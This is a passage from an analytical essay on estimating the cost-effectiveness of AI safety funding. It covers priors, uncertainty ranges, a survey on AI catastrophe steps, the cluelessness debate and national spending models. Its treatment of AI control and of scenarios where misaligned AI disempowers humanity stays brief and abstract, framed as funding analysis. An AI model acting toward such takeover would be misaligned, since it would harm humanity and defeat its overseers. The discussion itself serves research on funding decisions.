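Ben-Haim's lecture notes describe a way to compare projects without a prior. The donor sets a minimum acceptable result, then works out how large the error in each estimate would have to be, relative to its uncertainty, for the project to miss that minimum. Suppose one project has an estimated 100-fold advantage with an uncertainty of one power of ten, and another has an estimated 10-fold advantage with an uncertainty of 0.3 powers of ten. For a donor who would accept a 2-fold advantage, the second project is safer, because its estimate can be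 wrong by 2.3 times its stated uncertainty before the project misses the minimum, compared with 1.7 times for the first. For a donor who needs a 30-fold advantage, only the first project qualifies. With this method, donors decide what is good enough instead of guessing what typical projects achieve, which they may find easier.

Another objection concerns the shape of the prior. Under a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, a project 100 times better than the typical one is four standard deviations above the mean, and only about 1 in 30,000 projects would be that good. A donor who starts with this prior has nearly ruled out exceptional projects before looking at any. Ord objected in the comments that real distributions don't have this shape. Some health programmes do harm, which a log-normal distribution can't represent, and some save so much money that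 their cost-effectiveness is effectively infinite. Karnofsky answered that most of his argument didn't depend on the shape.

We can test that answer by changing the worked example slightly. Suppose 99% of projects follow the old prior and the other 1% belong to an exceptional group, centred on 100 times the typical project with the same spread. The claim is still 100.

| Error of the estimate | Chance that the project is exceptional | Median advantage, old prior → new prior | Mean advantage, old prior → new prior |
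|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5 → 2.7 | 4.3 → 12 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 10 → 18 | 14 → 58 |

Karnofsky is right that a rough estimate hardly moves the median. *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (Karnofsky 2014) makes the same case at more length, showing that very uncertain estimates barely change the prior even when it has fat tails. But it uses medians, on the grounds that fat tails produce unrealistically high means. Expected good depends on the mean, which nearly triples in the first row, with two-thirds of the resulting mean coming from the 5% chance that the project is exceptional.

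The objection is sound, but it doesn't justify the original claim. Even when the prior allows for exceptional projects, a rough estimate of 100 supports a mean advantage of only 12, and the average project under that prior already scores about 4. Halving the error raises the project's expected advantage far more than changing the prior did, so anyone with a high estimate has a reason to check its weakest input.

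## What a confidence interval on such an estimate can convey

Readers who want to adjust a high estimate towards a prior need to know how large its error might be, and would naturally look at the range printed beside it. In most of these models, that range is labelled a confidence interval, but the term has a stricter meaning in statistics.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The term fits one figure in Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp, which found that eight of 101 participants had plausibly changed careers. A standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15% for that rate. If someone drew a thousand groups of 101 from the same pool of possible participants and calculated an interval from each, about 950 of those intervals would contain the pool's true rate. The 95% isn't, strictly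 speaking, the probability that the true rate lies between 4% and 15%, although most readers take it that way.

NunoSempere is 90% sure that the existential risk removed by the AI safety community lies between 0.01% and 2%. This interval is subjective and not calculated from a sample. It is closer to what a donor wants to know than a sample-based confidence interval would be, but no procedure guarantees that such intervals will contain the true value nine times out of ten.

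A Monte Carlo simulation draws thousands of values from the modeller's beliefs. The result can look like a sample, but the draws add no information beyond what the modeller put in. Running four times as many would only locate the ends of the modeller's range more exactly. More camp participants would add information, because each one is a new fact about the world. With four times as many participants and the same share of career changers, the confidence interval would shrink to about 6% to 11%.

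### What the range leaves out

A simulated range covers parameter uncertainty (doubt about the numbers in the formula) but not structural uncertainty (doubt about the formula itself). The range also depends on how the modeller linked the inputs and how well they judged each input's range.

| What the range omits | Example from the models | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A missing pathway | NunoSempere's model has no way for safety work to increase risk | No draw shows harm |
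| A wrong formula | Denkenberger and colleagues assume logarithmic returns to spending | The range for the next dollar may be in the wrong place |
| Correlated inputs | Rethink Priorities draws every input independently | The range may be too wide or too narrow |
| Overconfidence | Any input that rests on judgement | Every range is too narrow |

Suppose a modeller is 70% sure that the formula is sound, in which case the 90% range has a 90% chance of containing the true value. If the formula is unsound, that chance might be 50%. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50%, or 78%. The modeller could widen the range until the overall chance reached 90%, but can't use the simulation to work out how much wider to make it, because the simulation contains only the one formula.

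### How often such ranges are right

People usually give ranges that are too narrow. When psychologists ask for 90% ranges on questions with known answers, commonly much more than a tenth of the ranges miss the true answer. AI safety has few known answers to check estimates against. One is the audience for the first AI in Context video, which was about 180 times the top of the range 80,000 Hours had expected. A single miss proves little, and this one is memorable because the video did so well, but view counts are much easier to predict than existential risk.

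A probability for a single event is harder to check than a range. *Communicating Uncertainty* reproduces the results of a 2006 survey on the probability that the bird-flu virus H5N1 would begin spreading efficiently between people within three years. It didn't, but that is compatible with both a 10% forecast and a 40% forecast. Researchers can only test probabilities across many forecasts, by checking whether events given a 10% chance happen about a tenth of the time, which nobody can do for human extinction.

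Overconfidence in the inputs can make the final interval far too narrow, because these models multiply many judgements. If NunoSempere's 90% ranges actually contained the true value only 60% of the time, log-normal inputs would need ranges about twice as wide on a logarithmic scale to achieve 90% coverage. The rebuilt estimate, which spanned a factor of 636, would then span a factor of about 300,000, from roughly $100,000 to $31 billion per basis point.

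Widening the ranges raises the mean benefit per dollar so much that the implied cost would fall from $8.4 million to about $37,000 per basis point. That figure isn't credible, because most of the expected benefit comes from the roughly 2% of draws in which the community removes more than 100 percentage points of risk, which is impossible. A modeller who widens the ranges to correct for overconfidence therefore also has to rule out impossible values and shrink the result towards a prior.

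### A range around a probability

Some of the inputs are themselves probabilities. Denkenberger and colleagues, for instance, put the existential risk from AI at 0.8% to 20%, with a mean of 8%. Some people think such a range is a mistake, because the catastrophe will either happen or not, and the 8% already reflects the forecaster's uncertainty. Someone betting on it should accept the same odds whether or not the 8% comes with a range.

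The case for a range is that two people can give the same probability but expect further research to change it by very different amounts. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and research won't change that. Gregory Lewis contrasts the coin with the question of whether it is now before noon in a place he has never heard of. He would also start at about 50%, but a few seconds of searching online would move his estimate almost to 0% or 100%.

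A consistent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after seeing new evidence. If a study would leave them at either p₁ or p₂, and q is the chance of ending at p₁, then

p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₂.

A forecaster who puts a risk at 8% might think a study has a one-in-five chance of moving that estimate to 32% and a four-in-five chance of moving it to 2%, or might think the study could move it only to 7% or 9%. A donor who could wait for the study needs to know which case they are in, though the objectors are right that the 8% is enough for a donor who must give today to a project whose benefit is proportional to the risk.

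Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, proposed that forecasters who feel unsure keep their exact number and add its resilience, meaning how far they expect it to move with more work. Such forecasters often round the number or replace it with a phrase such as "fairly unlikely". In one of his examples, a forecaster gives a 12% chance of famine in South Sudan that year and expects the figure to move by six points after another five hours of research. In another, the forecaster gives 12% with a 95% range of 0% to 45% for what the median superforecaster would say.

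Rounding loses information, and the resulting error affects everything a model calculates from the rounded number. In Lewis's example, rounding the famine risk from 12% to 10% makes those results a sixth too low. The forecasting data he cites partly support him. Sorting forecasts into seven coarse bins significantly reduced everyone's accuracy, including that of mediocre forecasters, but rounding to the nearest ten percentage points significantly reduced only superforecasters' accuracy. Lewis thinks the others lost a little accuracy too, but too little for the studies to detect. An error of a sixth hardly matters in a cost-effectiveness model where one input spans a factor of 200, so the second half of his proposal is more useful here.

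A forecaster can also check a resilience statement that predicts a six-point move by spending the five hours and seeing how far the estimate moves. But an estimate can be resilient for a bad reason. If no available evidence bears on how much risk the AI safety community has removed, another five hours of thought will barely change the guess, so it will seem as resilient as the estimate for the coin. Comparing the guess with what a better-informed forecaster would say reduces this problem, if such a forecaster exists.

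### "Dissolving AI Risk"

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates, the analyst who later reviewed the resilient-foods paper, tried to show that ranges around probabilities matter a great deal. Bates wrote the essay for a contest held by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that put the risk of catastrophe at about 15% if people build AGI. The essay uses a six-step model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which an out-of-control AI causes an existential catastrophe only if every step happens. Bates asked readers of online forums where people discuss existential risk for the probability of each step, given the ones before it, and got 42 replies.

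| Step, given that people build AGI | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Strong incentives to use it | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| It gets the chance to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
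| All six | 18.7% |

The third step excludes deliberate misuse, which Bates treated as a separate danger. Respondents' direct answers for the whole chain averaged 23.2%. Bates took the rough agreement with 18.7% as a sign that their answers were consistent.

Bates then replaced the averages with distributions, following a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why humanity sees no aliens.

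1. For the first step, pick one of the survey answers at random.
2. Do the same for each of the other five steps, usually landing on a different person each time.
3. Multiply the six answers to get the risk according to one synthetic forecaster.
4. Repeat 5,000 times.

More than half of the synthetic forecasters' risk estimates were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean was 1.6%, a twelfth of Bates's starting figure.

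A low answer for one step pulls a product of probabilities down more than a high answer can push it up. Six steps at 60% each multiply to 4.7%. Lowering one step to 10% gives 0.8%, while raising it to 100% gives only 7.8%. Bates concluded that people who multiply best guesses overlook this asymmetry, and that humanity probably lives in a low-risk world.

Commenters on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the forum version, found that most of the drop comes from the choice of average.

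| Way of summarising the same survey | Risk |
|---|---|
| Direct answers for the whole chain | 23.2% |
| Product of the average answers, averaging odds geometrically | 18.7% |
| Product of the average answers, averaging probabilities arithmetically | 9.74% |
| Arithmetic mean of the 5,000 synthetic forecasters | 9.65% |
| Geometric mean of each respondent's own product | 2.3% |
| Geometric mean of the 5,000 synthetic forecasters | 1.6% |

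The third and fourth rows agree because the mean of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their means. One commenter pointed this out, and Bates confirmed it with the survey data, attributing the small difference to missing answers. So replacing point estimates with distributions did not change the mean. It revealed the spread around the mean, which Bates then summarised with a statistic that gives very low values a lot of weight.

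In Denkenberger and colleagues' model, an AI risk of 9.65% implies a cost of about $32 million per basis point, while a risk of 1.6% implies about $196 million, six times as much. If a project removes a fixed share of the risk, its benefit is proportional to the risk, so its expected benefit depends on the arithmetic mean. The $32 million figure is therefore the right one for a donor to such a project, if the survey is at all informative. Bates replied in the comments that the best summary depends on the use and that any single number is misleading here.

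Geometric means of odds are arguably a good way to pool several people's forecasts of one event, since they have done well on past questions. But the method should be applied to each respondent's overall view, and the respondents seem to have two. Their direct answers pool to 23.2%, while the products of the probabilities they gave for each step pool to 2.3%. Either many of them had never multiplied their own probabilities together, or a few extremely low products pull the average down. Bates found consistency by comparing the direct answers with the product of the average probabilities for each step, instead of with each person's own product.

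The simulation also separates answers that came from the same person. Bates reported that 10 of the 42 respondents gave at least one probability below 10%, for a total of 19 such answers. Three people gave three or more, compared with the 0.3 people who would be expected to by chance. When the simulation assigns the 19 answers independently, at least 37% of synthetic forecasters receive one or more, compared with 24% of the real respondents. When Bates dropped extreme answers at a commenter's suggestion, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

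A model's structure matters as much as the averages. Another commenter multiplied six random numbers between 10% and 90% and got about 1.5% on average, so a long chain of steps yields a low risk even when the inputs contain no information about AI. Bates tested a four-step version and found that the geometric mean hardly changed. But every version assumes that only one AGI matters, which Bates lists as a limitation. If humanity had to get through ten such systems, each with an independent 1.6% risk, the total risk would be about 15%.

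The spread does matter to a donor who would act differently in a safe world and a dangerous one. Bates compared this to buying a house in a neighbourhood where the fire risk averages 10% a year. If some houses have a 50% risk because a careless electrician wired them, and the rest have a 1% risk, the buyer should find out who wired this one before paying for expensive insurance. A commenter objected that the survey can't show whether AI risk is divided in this way. One respondent might answer 50% because they think survival depends on something like a coin toss, and another because they think alignment is equally likely to be easy or nearly impossible. The survey records the same number for both, so its spread shows how much respondents disagree rather than how likely the world is to be safe.

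### When no single distribution fits

Everything so far assumes that the modeller can state one distribution, however wide. Some philosophers deny that this is reasonable for actions with very long-run effects. *Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) distinguishes two ways of not knowing what an action will lead to. In the simple kind, a donation might have vast unforeseeable effects, but nobody has any reason to expect them to be good rather than bad, and Greaves argues that a decision-maker may treat the two possibilities as balanced. In the complex kind, there are specific reasons on each side and no clear way to weigh them. For example, safety research might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also reassure companies into building dangerous systems sooner, and not knowing which effect is larger isn't enough reason to treat them as equal.

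One response is to use imprecise probabilities, which represent a person's beliefs as a set of distributions, each compatible with the evidence, rather than as a single distribution. A single distribution, even one as wide as 0.01% to 2%, has a mean that can guide a decision about a project, but a set of distributions has many means, and some may favour the project while others count against it.

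DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, adds a second problem. People are unaware of many possible consequences, and even the ones they can name, such as "misaligned AI takes over", cover a huge variety of futures. His example is work on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing damage even if they are misaligned. He divides the long-run future into four outcomes, each with a value in arbitrary units. In the two cases below, the work shifts the probabilities by the same amounts, and only the value of one outcome changes.

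| Long-run outcome | Change in its probability | Value, case A | Value, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that has disempowered humans settles space | −2 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fairly benevolent humans settle space | +1 point | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Fairly malevolent humans settle space | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| Net effect of the work | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

The work does good in case A but harm in case B, because DiGiovanni allows that a future run by benevolent humans might be worth less than one run by AI. The work also switches between doing good and doing harm in two further pairs, where he varies whether it lowers or raises the chance of an AI takeover, and whether it has side effects such as a war.

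The work breaks even when the benevolent future is worth 1.42, and DiGiovanni's range for that value runs from 0.2 to 2. Someone who spread their belief evenly over the range would use its midpoint of 1.1 and conclude that the work does harm. Someone who gave case A more than a 68% chance, and case B the rest, would conclude that it does good. DiGiovanni thinks nothing justifies either choice. He says he made the numbers up, and argues that any narrower ones would be made up too.

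He accepts that one action has better consequences than another only if it does better under every distribution in the set. AI control fails that test when compared with doing nothing, and he expects other projects to fail it too. He concludes that people should suspend judgement about which actions are best for the world as a whole. They can still act on other grounds, such as honesty or compassion.

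This goes much further than Greaves did in a later paper with William MacAskill. They thought that no reasonable set of beliefs would include the belief that work on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni quotes them and replies that they underrate how such work could backfire. His example shows how the sign of an estimate could flip, but he chose its ranges to straddle zero, so readers who think safety work is more likely to help than harm have to decide whether they can defend narrower ranges.

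### Having to choose anyway

A donor with $1 million must either give it away or keep it, and either choice favours some futures over others. If the goal is long-run good, funding AI control in the example makes sense only for someone who acts as if case A has at least a 68% chance. On this view, a donor who refuses to state a weight is still using one but hiding it. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, quotes Greaves as conceding that it may in the end be correct to calculate each option's expected value and choose the highest. He notes that the philosopher Andreas Mogensen calls that response naive.

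DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, replies that having to choose doesn't give us a reason to choose one option over the other. A traveller at an unmarked fork must go left or right, but that doesn't make the left road more likely to lead home. He's right, but his reply leaves the donor without advice, and a donor who wants to help people far in the future may prefer a weakly supported guess to none.

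Another objection is that DiGiovanni's argument would also apply to ordinary life, where people act on crude models and can't foresee all the consequences. He answers that people understand the mechanisms in everyday matters and have a record of success, but have neither advantage when they try to improve the far future. *The Train to Arbitraryland* asks where the line falls between problems clear enough for a best guess and problems too murky for one. This matters for AI safety because the steps between a grant and a good future vary widely in how well they can be estimated. A donor can make a good guess about whether a fellowship produces researchers, a poor one about whether those researchers lower the risk of extinction, and perhaps none about whether survival leads to a good future in a million years.

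In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum devoted a week to critiques of DiGiovanni's argument and received 76 essays. According to *Results cluelessness critiques competition*, the three judges, who included DiGiovanni and Mogensen, did not significantly change their minds, and they withheld a special prize of up to $50,000. Two of the winning essays contain ideas a donor could use.

The first approach keeps the set of distributions but rules out options that aren't best under any of them. Suppose project X does 10 units of good under one distribution and Y does none, and the figures are reversed under another. Project Z does 4 units under both. Tossing a coin between X and Y has an expected value of 5 under either distribution, so it beats Z, even though Z looks safe. If returns don't diminish, splitting the money equally between X and Y also gives 5. One of the judges liked the argument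 but doubted that being best under a single distribution is a strong reason to choose a project, since the same project may look terrible under another.

Magnus Vinding proposed degrees of preference instead of a yes-or-no answer. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. For AI control, the two cases above give a range from −0.0122 to +0.0058, with a midpoint of −0.0032 and a half-width of 0.009. Doing nothing scores exactly zero, so its half-width is also zero. The result is −0.36, a moderate preference for doing nothing. But if the top value for the benevolent future were 3 instead of 2, the result would be +0.13, which favors AI control. A judge who commented on the essay raised a similar problem, that the edges of such a set are hopelessly fuzzy in practice.

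Under all of these proposals, someone still has to judge how much weight each case deserves. A modeller can still help by reporting how much weight the favourable cases would need for the project to be worth funding. Two people who disagree about whether case A deserves 50% or 80% can then see that this is the source of their disagreement, and someone who thinks no number is defensible can see exactly what they are declining to estimate.

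### Reporting an estimate

*Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, from the Analysts' Uncertainty Toolkit, recommends reporting effects with confidence intervals and explaining in plain language how much uncertainty they represent. An estimate made mostly of judgements needs more than that. Six items would cover most of what a donor has to know, and NunoSempere's estimate for technical safety research shows how they might look.

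| Item | NunoSempere's estimate |
|---|---|
| Conditional statement | If the community's past effect was good, and new researchers do as well as the average so far, then the figures below hold |
| Mean beside the interval | $7.4 million per basis point from the mean benefit; 90% subjective interval $1.8 million to $1.25 billion |
| Chance of harm | Assumed to be zero |
| Dominant input | Risk removed so far, 0.01% to 2%, chosen by feel |
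| Results under rival worldviews | About $9 per present life; about four times the cost for someone who thinks AI risk is low; no verdict for someone who accepts DiGiovanni's argument |
| Evidence that would change the answer | Whether AI companies use methods that safety researchers developed, and would have developed them anyway |

The zero in the third row is an assumption, so readers need to know how wrong it could be. If the harm would be twice as large as the good, the expected benefit turns negative once the chance of harm passes one third. NunoSempere worries that the community helped start leading AI companies, which makes a chance of harm that large hard to dismiss for the community as a whole, though this is less of a concern for a research grant.

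The figure of $9 per present life comes from dividing $7.4 million by the 800,000 present lives that a one-basis-point reduction in risk would save in expectation. Saving a life through global health costs roughly $4,500, so even a donor who cares only about people alive today would strongly favour safety research. A result this favourable is a reason to recheck the dominant input. The superforecasters' low forecasts already cast doubt on its upper end of 2%. Lowering that upper end to 0.4% raises the estimate from the log-normal version of the model from $8.4 million to about $37 million per basis point, or $46 per present life.

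Modellers most often leave out the last item. The low end of the range would be hard to defend if the main AI companies turned out to rely on methods from external safety research that they wouldn't have developed themselves, and the high end would be hard to defend if they had ignored that research. NunoSempere could add a resilience statement, such as how far the 2% would probably move after a day of discussing such cases with people who work at the companies.

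## When a cost-effectiveness model is worth building

A day spent checking the weakest input of an estimate is wasted if nobody would act differently afterwards. Economists call the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it the value of information. For a cost-effectiveness model it is roughly

value of the model = size of the decision × chance that the model rightly changes it × gain from the change − cost of modelling − expected loss from being misled.

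Suppose a model has a 10% chance of moving a grant to a project that is twice as good. On a $100,000 grant, the switch would do as much extra good as giving the original project another $100,000, so a 10% chance of it is worth $10,000. On a $100 million grant, the same chance is worth $10 million, though the model may take no more work to build.

Arb Research charged $10,000 to assess AI Safety Camp, so at those odds the assessment would just pay for itself on a $100,000 grant. The table shows the break-even grant for other costs, ignoring the risk of being misled. The cost for resilient foods is the roughly 20 hours Rethink Priorities spent on its estimate, at $100 an hour. The last row is hypothetical.

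| Cost of the model | Break-even grant, 10% chance of doubling the good | Break-even grant, 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 (20 hours) | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| $10,000 (Arb's fee) | $100,000 | $1 million |
| $300,000 (a small team for a year) | $3 million | $30 million |

### When the model is wrong

A model can also lead a donor to fund a worse project. Suppose a donor can fund a safe project that does 10 units of good per dollar, or a risky one that has a 20% chance of doing 40 units and otherwise does nothing. The risky project averages 8 units, so without more information the donor should choose the safe one. If the donor could first find out for certain whether the risky project works, the average would rise from 10 units to 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16, so certainty would be worth 6 units per dollar.

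No cost-effectiveness model of AI safety work provides certainty. Suppose this one's results support the risky project in 70% of the cases where the project would work and 20% of the cases where it wouldn't.

| What happens | Chance | Change in good per dollar | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The donor rightly switches | 14% | +30 | +4.2 |
| The donor wrongly switches | 16% | −10 | −1.6 |
| The donor keeps the safe project | 70% | 0 | 0 |
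| Total | | | +2.6 |

More than half of the switches are mistakes, but the model is still worth using because a correct switch gains three times as much as a mistaken one loses. Following the model would do more harm than good if it led donors to choose the risky project in more than about 53% of the cases where that project fails. A donor who knew this would ignore the model and lose only the cost of building it, while donors who trust a bad model lose more.

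Froolow, who builds cost-effectiveness models for a large pharmaceutical company, points out that a wrong choice does more harm when it moves more money. Health economists routinely calculate what better information would be worth, and Froolow did so for GiveWell's 2022 model. Froolow estimated that repeating an influential deworming trial would be worth $500,000. Learning how causes of death have changed since the original trials in the places where one charity gives out vitamin A would be worth $1 million. Froolow divided both figures by ten because GiveWell spreads its money over many charities, and warned that the input ranges were guesses made to demonstrate the method.

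Sometimes further research isn't worth doing. Froolow cites a 2015 analysis in which Claxton and colleagues found that more information about streptokinase, a drug given after heart attacks, had negligible value while large trials were still going on. Doctors could have adopted the drug five years earlier, without several expensive trials.

Some inputs dominate a model's result but aren't worth studying, because no study would settle them. In Froolow's analysis, moral inputs such as the discount rate moved GiveWell's results more than factual ones did, and no trial can determine the right discount rate. AI safety models also have this problem with factual inputs, such as how much risk the community has already removed.

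A sceptic can conclude that such models add little unless the decision is very large. Several people have made parts of this argument. *List of ways in which cost-effectiveness estimates can be misleading* describes a small project that applies to many donors and funds, where the time they spend assessing the application might be the project's main cost. A commenter on smountjoy's post about David Thorstad's view of cost-effectiveness analysis thought that, for politics and the far future, the error bars may be too wide for expected values to be useful. Both objections are reasonable for a $20,000 grant but weaker for a career choice or a national budget, and people have built models for both kinds of decision.

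### A student's career calculator

In 2026, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania spent about a month estimating how much good one more AI safety researcher does, with help from an AI model. The alternative was to start a company and donate the profits, so the student expressed the answer as the donation to GiveWell's charities that would do as much good. The student chose inputs meant to be cautious.

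The result was $5.1 million a year. The published inputs lead to it roughly as follows.

1. The student graduates in May 2029 and expects AGI about 3.6 years later, which ends the career. Beginners produce 0.3 times as much as an average researcher for two years and 0.7 times as much after that, so the whole career amounts to 1.7 average years.
2. The field's total is about 15,000 researcher-years. An extra 1.7 is about 0.016% of a doubling.
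3. Each doubling of research cuts the risk by 5% of its current level. The career therefore removes about 0.0008% of the risk.
4. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.75%. Multiplying gives an absolute reduction of about 6 in 100 million.
5. Only 30% of that counts, because somebody else might have done the same work.
6. About 90 billion people are at stake, so the career saves about 1,650 lives in expectation.
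7. GiveWell's charities save a life for about $4,000. The career is worth $6.6 million.

The 90 billion is the 8 billion people alive now plus half of the 165 billion who might follow them. The student got the 165 billion by dividing 3.3 billion births per generation by a 2% risk per generation of extinction from other causes, and halved it because an AI catastrophe might not be permanent.

The published total in step 7 is $13.6 million, about twice what the inputs give. A 10% cut per doubling would account for nearly all of the difference, and 10% is the top of the range that the student took from a forum comment. In another comment, the student gave the calculator's setting as 7%, which would produce about $9.3 million. The text and the spreadsheet may simply have become inconsistent over time.

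The arithmetic in the remaining steps is correct. If AGI goes well, it might soon save the people a malaria charity would have saved, so the student values a dollar given to GiveWell at 74 cents. Matching $13.6 million then takes $18.4 million in donations, or $5.1 million a year over the 3.6 years. If the starting figure is $6.6 million, the same steps give about $2.5 million a year.

| Change | Donations needed per year | Source |
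|---|---|---|
| None | $5.1 million | Published |
| Multiply the stated inputs by hand | $2.5 million | Calculated |
| Superforecasters' risk of 0.38% | $2.5 million | Published |
| A 3% cut per doubling | $1 million | Published |
| Count only people alive now | $450,000 | Scaled from $5.1 million |
| A 30% chance that the work raises the risk by as much as it would have lowered it | $2 million | Scaled from $5.1 million |

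The result of the 3% test doesn't match the stated inputs either. Replacing 5% with 3% should lower the $5.1 million figure to $3.1 million, or to about $1.5 million if the superforecasters' risk estimate is kept.

For most graduates a factor of two makes no difference, because they could donate neither $5.1 million nor $2.5 million a year. But three sceptical beliefs are nearly enough to reject AI safety work, though the student argued that it would take many. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' risk estimate, expects a 3% cut per doubling and counts only people alive now gets about $67,000 a year from the stated inputs. A successful founder could give that much, and plenty of people hold all three views.

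The most serious omission is the possibility that the work does harm. One commenter believed that much past safety research had sped up AI development by making AI easier to sell. The student suggested adding a 10% chance that the work raises the risk as much as it would otherwise lower it. This would lower the estimate by only a fifth, while a 50% chance would reduce it to zero. The commenter thought the settings mattered less than being able to explain why earlier work did harm and how one's own work would avoid it.

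Other commenters asked why the calculator compared research with donations to global health. The student wanted to persuade friends who believed in global health but doubted the risk from AI. For the student's own choice, the comparison should be different, because a founder could donate to AI safety instead. Suppose $150,000 a year, the top of NunoSempere's range for the cost of a person in the field, pays for a researcher who is as good as the student and wouldn't otherwise have had a job. Donating that much then does as much good as taking the job. This amount is about a thirtieth of the published threshold. It depends on whether the field is shorter of money or of able people, but not on the risk, the effect of research or the number of people at stake.

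The student considered extending the calculator to careers in biosecurity and nuclear risk, but would act on the comparison only if one career came out much better, and had a hunch that this meant "5x or higher". That margin seems sensible for comparing two careers that both aim to prevent extinction, because the number of people at stake cancels out. It is too small for a comparison with global health, where that number alone can change the answer elevenfold.

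### How much a country should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones models the far larger decision of what share of GDP the United States should spend on lowering the risk that AI kills everyone. He counts only Americans alive today and assumes that somebody will build advanced AI regardless.

In the model, a typical American divides income between consumption and safety for a period of T years. At the end of the period the catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and survivors go on to enjoy the rest of their lives. More safety spending means less consumption now and a better chance of having that future. At the best share of income, s,

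s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones starts with deliberately low figures: an effectiveness of 0.01, a 1% risk, and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). Their product is 1.8%, so even these figures seem to justify spending nearly 2% of GDP.

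The full model needs a curve that relates spending to risk. If the country spends k years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is

δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ(1 − ξ)ᵏ].

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money could ever remove, φ | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP removes, ξ | 50% | 0% to 99% |
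| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the risk strikes, T | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Jones noted in slides from August 2025 that, at the baseline, spending a whole year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He draws each input from a uniform distribution over its range. Across 10 million draws, the best share of GDP to spend averages 8.1%. It is at least 1% in 65.1% of draws and zero in 33.1%, mostly those where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

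In a Stanford article (Gilson, 2026), Jones says of AI safety spending, "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is", but that it is far above current spending. The article puts one percent of GDP at more than $310 billion a year. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) compares Jones's results with worldwide AI safety spending of just over $100 million in 2024, a gap of 3,000-fold or more. The gap has since narrowed, as Coefficient Giving alone expects to make AI grants worth about ten times the 2024 total in 2026.

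### Do Jones's figures add up?

In his baseline case, Jones recommends spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $134,000 per person at his figure of $85,000 of GDP per person. This lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, about a quarter of what the spending costs.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones's equation compares the lost consumption with the value of a life, measured in years of consumption, but it counts only one year of the loss even though the spending continues for ten. Solving the equation this way with his inputs reproduces the 15.8% and his other results.

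Counting all ten years has the same effect on the answer as dividing the risk by ten. Jones notes that the best amount to spend would be zero if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, so zero is also the corrected answer for a 1% risk.

| Case | Published share of GDP | Share when every year's spending counts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
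| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0 |
| One year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0 |
| The risk strikes in 5 years | 16.9% | 0 |
| The risk strikes in 20 years | 10.2% | 0 |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| Risk of 5% | Not given | 8.3% |
| Risk of 10% | Not given | 15.8% |

In the corrected version, spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%. Some spending is worthwhile in only about a sixth of the simulated draws, compared with two-thirds in the published version. If the risk can be as high as 10%, a range Jones also tried, the share rises to about half.

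So at Jones's baseline, a 1% risk isn't enough to justify large spending, though the case still holds for people who think the risk is higher. He cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though superforecasters put the risk far lower.

It also holds if spending reduces risk more effectively than he assumes. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* asked how much risk reduction each dollar buys, which the summary didn't mention. In Jones's baseline, the first basis point of risk reduction costs about $900 billion. NunoSempere's upper limit for a worthwhile project was about $3 billion per basis point. If the life an average American would have left in ten years is valued at $7.5 million, a basis point is worth about $255 billion to the country. Whether to spend anything therefore depends on which of the first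 two figures is closer to the true cost, and Jones has no data on that.

In his slides, Jones calls spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP, "straightforward to justify". By the same valuation, $100 billion pays for itself if it lowers the risk by 0.4 basis points, such as from 1% to 0.996%. That seems achievable if the money is well spent. The commenter doubted it would be. People working on AI risk often accuse one another of making it worse, and the commenter feared a sudden $100 billion a year could leave the world in more danger than spending nothing. Jones's curve can't represent this possibility, because it assumes that more spending never raises the risk.

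### Asteroids and the value of a life

The economist Judith Chevalier accepts Jones's conclusion that society should invest significantly, but in *Existential AI risk* (2025) she asks whether governments really value protection from extinction at $10 million per life. She looks at what the United States has spent on defence against asteroids.

1. An asteroid has a chance of about 2.4 in a million each year of devastating the country.
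2. She guesses that American efforts since 2015, including a test that deflected an asteroid in 2022, have halved that risk.
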